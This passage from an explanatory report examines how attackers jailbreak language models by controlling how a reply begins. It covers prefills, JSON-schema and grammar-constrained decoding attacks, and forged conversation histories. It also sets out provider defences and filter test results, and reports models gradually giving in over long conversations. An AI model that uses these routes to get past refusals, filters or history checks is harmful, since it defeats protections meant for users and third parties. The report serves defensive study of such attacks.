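Without a filter, DictAttack also succeeded on 96.0% of requests on GPT-5 and 99.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are weaker evidence about forced openings, because DictAttack also disguises the request. AutoDAN-Turbo, an input-only attack, reached 96.0% on GPT-4o without a filter, almost as high as DictAttack's rate. With filters on, AutoDAN-Turbo fell to 26.0%, while DictAttack still succeeded 75.8% of the time against a filter that read both the message and the schema.

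The researchers also examined next-token probabilities on one open model, Phi-3.5-MoE. An agreeing opening alone hardly reduced the probability of a refusal, but requiring JSON cut it by about half. With EnumAttack, outright refusals disappeared, although harmless answers were still likely. On this model, the unfamiliar format did more to reduce refusals than the agreement did.

A grammar can also work as an attack without dictating particular words. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, asked for malicious programs and supplied an ordinary Python grammar. The model could not refuse in English because an English refusal is not valid Python. Wei and colleagues had asked models to avoid the words of refusal, but a grammar enforces the restriction.

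Across five models accessed through APIs, the average success rate rose from 22.0% to 67.4%. By a stricter measure, which required the code to do what the request asked, it rose from 11.0% to 36.6%. The best input-only attack averaged 40.0% by the looser measure, so access to the grammar helped considerably. It helped much less on GPT-5, where the grammar attack succeeded on 55.5% of requests in one set and the best input-only attack on 53.3%.

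GPT-5 often responded to the grammar with a Python statement that does nothing, effectively refusing in code. When the researchers banned that statement, the success rate on the same set rose to 70.3%. They then trained smaller models to write varied, harmless code whenever they could not refuse in words. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this training lowered the attack's average success rate from 83.1% to 5.6%. Training on ordinary refusals lowered it only to 77.4%, which supports the explanation that the model had learned to refuse in English but not in code.

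Constrained decoding can give an attacker more control than a prefill. The model can still refuse partway through a reply that begins with a prefill, whereas the grammar used in constrained decoding applies to the whole output and can block the token that ends the reply. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts harmful internal states during generation. The training reduced EnumAttack's success rate from 84% to 32%, but combining EnumAttack with AutoDAN-Turbo raised it to 78%.

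Providers can limit this control by letting a refusal override the schema. OpenAI promised in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that models could still refuse unsafe requests, and it warns developers in its current guide, *Structured Outputs*, that a refusal may not match their schema. The results on GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggest that allowing refusals is not enough, because the model may not refuse. Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about the attacks in early 2025 but could not see what either company changed.

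According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, refusals also take priority over the schema. The grammar does not apply to Claude's reasoning, so Claude can consider a request before the grammar restricts its output. Anthropic does not allow a prefill with a JSON schema, but the schema may contain fixed values. Neither study tested Claude. Zhang and colleagues left it out because Anthropic's API did not offer structured outputs when they ran their tests.

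### What a chat window allows

The table compares a consumer chat website with a developer API that rejects prefills.

| Method | Chat website | Developer API | Who chooses the reply's first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an opening | Available | Available | The model |
| Typing real role markers | Only if the service lets them through | Only if the service lets them through | The attacker |
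| Imitating a role's style | Available | Available | The model |
| Inventing earlier replies as separate turns | Unavailable if the provider keeps the history | Available if the caller sends the history | The model |
| Supplying a schema or grammar | Normally unavailable | Available if the API offers it | The attacker can limit or fix the choice |

An app built on an API usually gives its users no more control than a chat website does. On a homework site, for example, the developer sends the conversation history and sets any output schema, while the pupil writes only a message. But an attacker can often open a developer account and use the API directly.

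On a chat website that handles markers and history properly, the user can influence how the reply opens but cannot dictate it, so Carlini and colleagues' assumption fits that setting. A caller who can supply a schema to an API may still be able to force words into the reply or block a refusal, so the assumption does not fit every API that rejects prefills.

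## What deployed chatbots accept and filter

An attacker's control over the start of a reply depends on the service they use to reach the model. The table shows the main routes in late 2026. The last column covers filters, which can stop a harmful reply that the model would otherwise deliver.

| Route to the model | Who assembles the template | Can a request end in a half-written reply? | Can the attacker change earlier replies? | Who decides which filters run? |
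|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat app | The provider | No | No, if the provider keeps the history | The provider |
| Claude API, version 4.6 and later | Anthropic | No | Yes, though newer models may lose their earlier reasoning | Anthropic |
| OpenAI API | OpenAI | No | Yes | OpenAI |
| Gemini through Google's API | Google | Yes, on the models researchers tested | Yes | Google, with some filters left to the caller |
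| Open-weight model run by a host | The host | Depends on the host | Yes, if the caller sends the history | The host |
| Open-weight model run locally | The user's own software | Yes | Yes | The user |

Much of the information on prefills comes from Do, who compared services in 2026. He quotes an OpenAI engineer who told developers that prefilling was useful but "so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Google's Vertex AI accepted prefills for Gemini and rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three common programs for running open-weight models, accept prefills by default, so a company that uses one to serve customers has to add its own check to block them.

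Amazon's Bedrock, which hosts models from several developers, rejected every prefill that Do sent to DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B. When Struppek and colleagues ran versions of the same models themselves, their best prefill strategies succeeded on more than 90% of requests. The protection therefore came from Bedrock, and an attacker can avoid it by downloading the weights or using a host that accepts prefills.

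A service can also accept a request that ends in an assistant message without treating that message as a prefill. Microsoft's Azure accepted such requests for GPT-4o, but Do notes that the model may backtrack. Azure may have treated the text as a finished reply and started a new one, as OpenAI's API probably did in Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5. Agno, a framework for building AI agents, deliberately adds a user message whenever a conversation with a newer Claude model would end in an assistant message, according to its *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The request goes through, but Claude writes its new reply from the first token.

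### How Anthropic withdrew prefills

In 2025, Anthropic still recommended prefilling in its guide for developers, as a way to control formats and keep Claude in character during role-play. Prefills did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before it answers.

Anthropic stopped accepting prefills with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A request that ends in a half-written reply now returns an error. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* listed this among the changes that would break existing software.

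In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic presents the withdrawal of prefilling as part of an API change and calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It does not say outright that misuse was the reason, and it gives no cases or figures. The phrase could refer to what customers had done or to what Anthropic's own testers had found they could do.

The withdrawal also changed how Anthropic scores its safety tests. In its automated audits, one model, the investigator, tries to provoke bad behaviour in another. The investigator can still prefill Opus 4.6, because this helps to draw out the model's descriptions of itself. But Anthropic tells the scoring model not to count behaviour after a prefill towards many of the scores, on the grounds that it offers no opportunity for real-world misuse. For those scores, Anthropic assumes an attacker has only the access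 that customers have. Researchers who want models to withstand any forced opening would count this behaviour as a failure.

The investigator now relies more on complete invented replies, which API customers can still send. Opus 4.6 was still vulnerable to these, but slightly less than Opus 4.5. Later models did not steadily improve. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, for selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reported that Mythos 5 was somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models.

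Claude models released before version 4.6 kept prefilling, so it will disappear completely only when Anthropic has retired them all. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the retirement of Opus 4.1 in August 2026. In later entries, Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to retire on 30 November and warned that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 can return an error on Haiku 5.5, which succeeded it in October.

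The restriction also applies on other companies' clouds. A post on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, reproduces the error, which requires the conversation to end with a user message. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, the developer cormierjohn got the same message for Opus 4.7 on Databricks, a data platform. A Databricks employee replied that Databricks was rejecting the request and that Anthropic's own API would accept it. That is probably wrong, since the error has the same wording as the one on Google's cloud and Agno reports that version 4.6 and later reject prefills everywhere.

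Do argues that rejecting such requests has no effect on normal use, but cormierjohn listed several ordinary uses that stopped working, including resuming a reply after an interruption. Anthropic suggests replacements, including structured outputs, which can still give a caller some control over the words of a reply.

Newer Claude models also restrict other settings that can help an attacker. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature or similar sampling options, which some repeated-sampling attacks vary. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, callers can no longer turn off that model's reasoning. Anthropic had found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests with reasoning off, and Struppek and colleagues found the same for gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic does not give safety as the reason for either change.

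### Preserved thinking and edited histories

In September 2026, with the release of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to restrict how API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation. The restriction, called preserved thinking, concerns the model's reasoning. Claude's API returns that reasoning as an encrypted thinking block, which the customer's software sends back with the history so that Claude can build on it. The check works as follows:

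1. Claude produces a thinking block during one of its turns.
2. The customer's software sends the block back in a later request, together with the conversation so far.
3. The API compares the system prompt, the list of tools and every message before the block with those that originally produced it.
4. If they match, Claude can read the block. If anything has changed, the API returns an error or, if the customer has chosen this setting, removes the block and continues.

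Anthropic introduced the check to prevent distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs without permission. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's article for customers, explains that someone could edit the text before a block and get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The article does not describe the check as a defence against jailbreaks.

The check first applied to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. It covers these accounts on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Since November, Anthropic has applied it to every account that uses Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On a service that resells access, such as OpenRouter, enforcement depends on which provider handles the request, and OpenRouter passes any error on to its customer.

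Preserved thinking does little to stop the forged histories that Russinovich and Salem used. A developer can have a real conversation with Claude and then edit an early reply so that Claude appears to have offered the forbidden bread recipe. Any later thinking block fails the check, but the developer can have the API remove the block and keep the edited text. A wholly invented history contains no thinking blocks to check.

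A developer can also add an invented reply without editing anything. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, allows another company's model to take a turn in the conversation. The developer appends that turn as ordinary text, and Claude's earlier reasoning stays valid. Someone could presumably write such a turn by hand.

Anthropic also offers an optional feature called message threads, which stores the conversation on its servers so that customers send only new messages. Anthropic introduced it to make requests smaller and faster. Forging earlier replies would be much harder if a provider required such a feature and accepted only user messages, but Claude's API still lets customers send the full history.

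### Chatbot users and API account holders

A customer of a chatbot built on an API, such as the pupil on the homework site, cannot use the developer's API access, including any option to prefill, unless the site forwards whatever message list the browser sends. An attacker can get direct API access by opening a developer account or using a leaked key to another company's account. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting companies restrict the network addresses that can use their keys, partly to limit the damage from a leak. People who buy API access through a reseller may also get much of a developer's control without an account at the original provider.

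The account holder is easier to identify than an anonymous chat user, and the provider can close the account. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform or reseller identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then ban one customer instead of the whole platform or reseller. It offers its most capable models with fewer safeguards, such as Mythos 5.2, only to organisations it has verified.

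An API caller can also leave out instructions that the provider adds on its own website. Anthropic sent plain harmful requests in seven languages to several models, first through the API with no system prompt and then with the system prompt from Claude's website.

| Model | Replies not counted as harmless, API | Replies not counted as harmless, website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 1.49% |
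| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.54% | 1.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.29% | 1.71% |

The website's instructions cut the failure rate by about half on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The requests contained no jailbreak, so an attacker with API access has a small advantage even without one.

### Filters on the request and the reply

Some providers run filters alongside the model, and a prefill overcomes only the model's own tendency to refuse. An input filter can still detect the plainly worded request in a prefill attack, and an output filter can detect a bread recipe even if the attacker wrote the first few words.

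With both kinds of filter, an attack succeeds with probability

P(passes input filter) × P(model answers) × P(passes output filter)

where each factor is conditional on the attack having passed the earlier stages. In an invented example, the input filter misses 10% of plain requests, the model answers 70% of them after a prefill, and the output filter misses 20% of the answers. The prefill attack then succeeds 1.4% of the time. A disguised request gets past the input filter 50% of the time, the model answers it 40% of the time, and the output filter misses 30% of the answers, which gives 6%. Without filters, the prefill would have been the stronger attack, at 70% against 40%. An attacker could still prefill a disguised request to raise the middle factor, so filters make prefills less valuable without making them useless.

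Anthropic's cyberattack filter on Fable 5 has two stages. A probe screens all traffic using the model's internal state and sends suspicious conversations to a second classifier, which is a separate language model. The combined results of both stages determine whether a conversation is blocked. Anthropic based the design on its earlier constitutional classifiers. It trained the second classifier on examples of harmful cyber conversations, including attacks that its automated testers generated.

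A probe of this kind might detect harm even after a prefill, because internal signs of harm lasted longer than signs of refusal in the small open models that Yang and colleagues studied.

When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the service usually passes it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Opus 5.5, a later model, instead returns a refusal that names the policy area, and Anthropic lets developers choose another model to retry the request. A refusal can come before any output or partway through a reply. If it comes partway through, the attacker may keep the text already sent.

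The filters on Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and building advanced AI models. On other subjects, more depends on the model's own refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the same arrangement, with extra safeguards only on the general-use version.

Strict filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic prohibits some techniques that defenders regularly use, such as evading security software, because they are common in real attacks. A journalist reports in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* that asking "What is protein?" switched him from Fable 5 to the weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer. Anthropic measured refusal rates of 0.01% to 0.49% on harmless requests to Fable 5. Those rates probably exclude cases like this one, because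 the weaker model still answers.

### How the filters performed in tests

Before Fable 5's release, Anthropic and several outside groups tried to get past its cyber filters. Anthropic reports the following results, some of which come from tests on Opus 4.8 with nearly the same filters.

| Testers | Access and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Manual and automated attacks, a few days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, some steps of longer attacks after about two more days |
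| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours, no API access | Two jailbreaks for specific tasks, none that worked generally |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions, no API access | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Custom software and repeated attempts | A jailbreak for one browser exploit and several simpler tasks, but none that worked generally |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No jailbreak |

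Participants in the bug bounty had more control than a chat user has, since they could write the system prompt and add tools. But they could not automate their attacks through an API or retry from an earlier point once the filter blocked them. The government testers had automated methods and succeeded much faster. Differences in skill may explain part of this, and the institute warned against using its testing time to measure the filters' strength.

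Anthropic's own automated attacker could send up to 400 messages, return to an earlier point after a block and break a task into harmless-looking pieces. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its normal filters. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 suggests that filters can matter more than the model's own refusals, even when the attacker fully controls the conversation history.

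In a test of browser exploits, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. 10a Labs found that the filters recognised the overall pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared. A reply that looks harmless by itself, or a short exchange at the start of a longer attack, may therefore get through.

Filters also help against prompt injection by third parties, who can't supply a prefill. In one test, an attacking system attacked each of 40 coding tasks 200 times. Against Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded without additional safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards reduced the number of tasks with at least one successful attempt from 23 to 15. Anthropic considers the test easier for attackers than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know the exact setup and risk detection if they keep trying.

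### Prefill tests on commercial services

Do ran prefill attacks on models that he reached through commercial services or hosted internally. He made 420 attempts on each model, using 14 kinds of attack. Some began the reply with a simple agreement, some began it in a format such as JSON, and others first invented a conversation in which the model had agreed to drop its restrictions. He tried to get the models to write malicious code or reveal their system prompts.

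| Model | Service | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google Vertex AI | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Google Vertex AI | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Hosted internally | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Hosted internally | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o | Microsoft Azure | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Hosted internally | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | Microsoft Azure | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Google Vertex AI | 0%, prefill rejected |
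| DeepSeek-R1 | Amazon Bedrock | 0%, prefill rejected |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Amazon Bedrock | 0%, prefill rejected |

These rates are much lower than those in most academic studies of prefills, partly because they average over all 14 kinds of attack. Other researchers often report only the best prefill's rate, or count a request as a success if any of several prefills works. The attacks also had different aims, with some trying to reveal a system prompt and others trying to get an answer to a harmful request.

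The tests support Do's conclusion that a service can stop a prefill by rejecting it, but they show little about how much a prefill adds to an attack's success, because Do did not report results for the same requests without one. The most effective attacks combined a prefill with an invented conversation, and the successes on GPT-4o came mainly from disguising the request as a repetition or formatting task. If Azure did not continue the supplied text, the GPT-4o results do not measure prefilling. Do's report recommends that companies test for this attack, and TrendAI sells the scanning tool that Do used.

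### Evidence of real misuse

The clearest account of real attackers with API access concerns distillation, the copying of a model's abilities. Anthropic says that people who do this to its models commonly alter earlier turns of a conversation, sometimes using thousands of fake accounts, and that this abuse is most concentrated among new accounts. These attackers want the model's reasoning rather than an answer to a forbidden question, but their methods show that some real attackers use developer access and edit more than the user's message. Closing accounts is a limited defence against a well-organised group that uses thousands of them.

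Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic reviewed conversations on Claude's website and app, where users had to influence Claude through their own messages. It found that Claude more often gave in gradually over a long conversation than produced unwanted material in the first few turns. Anthropic describes the gradual cases as ones in which a user persuades Claude to fulfil a request that it would have refused at the start. Some of these users may not have set out to attack the model, and the review covered only conversations that users had rated or Anthropic's harm classifiers had flagged.
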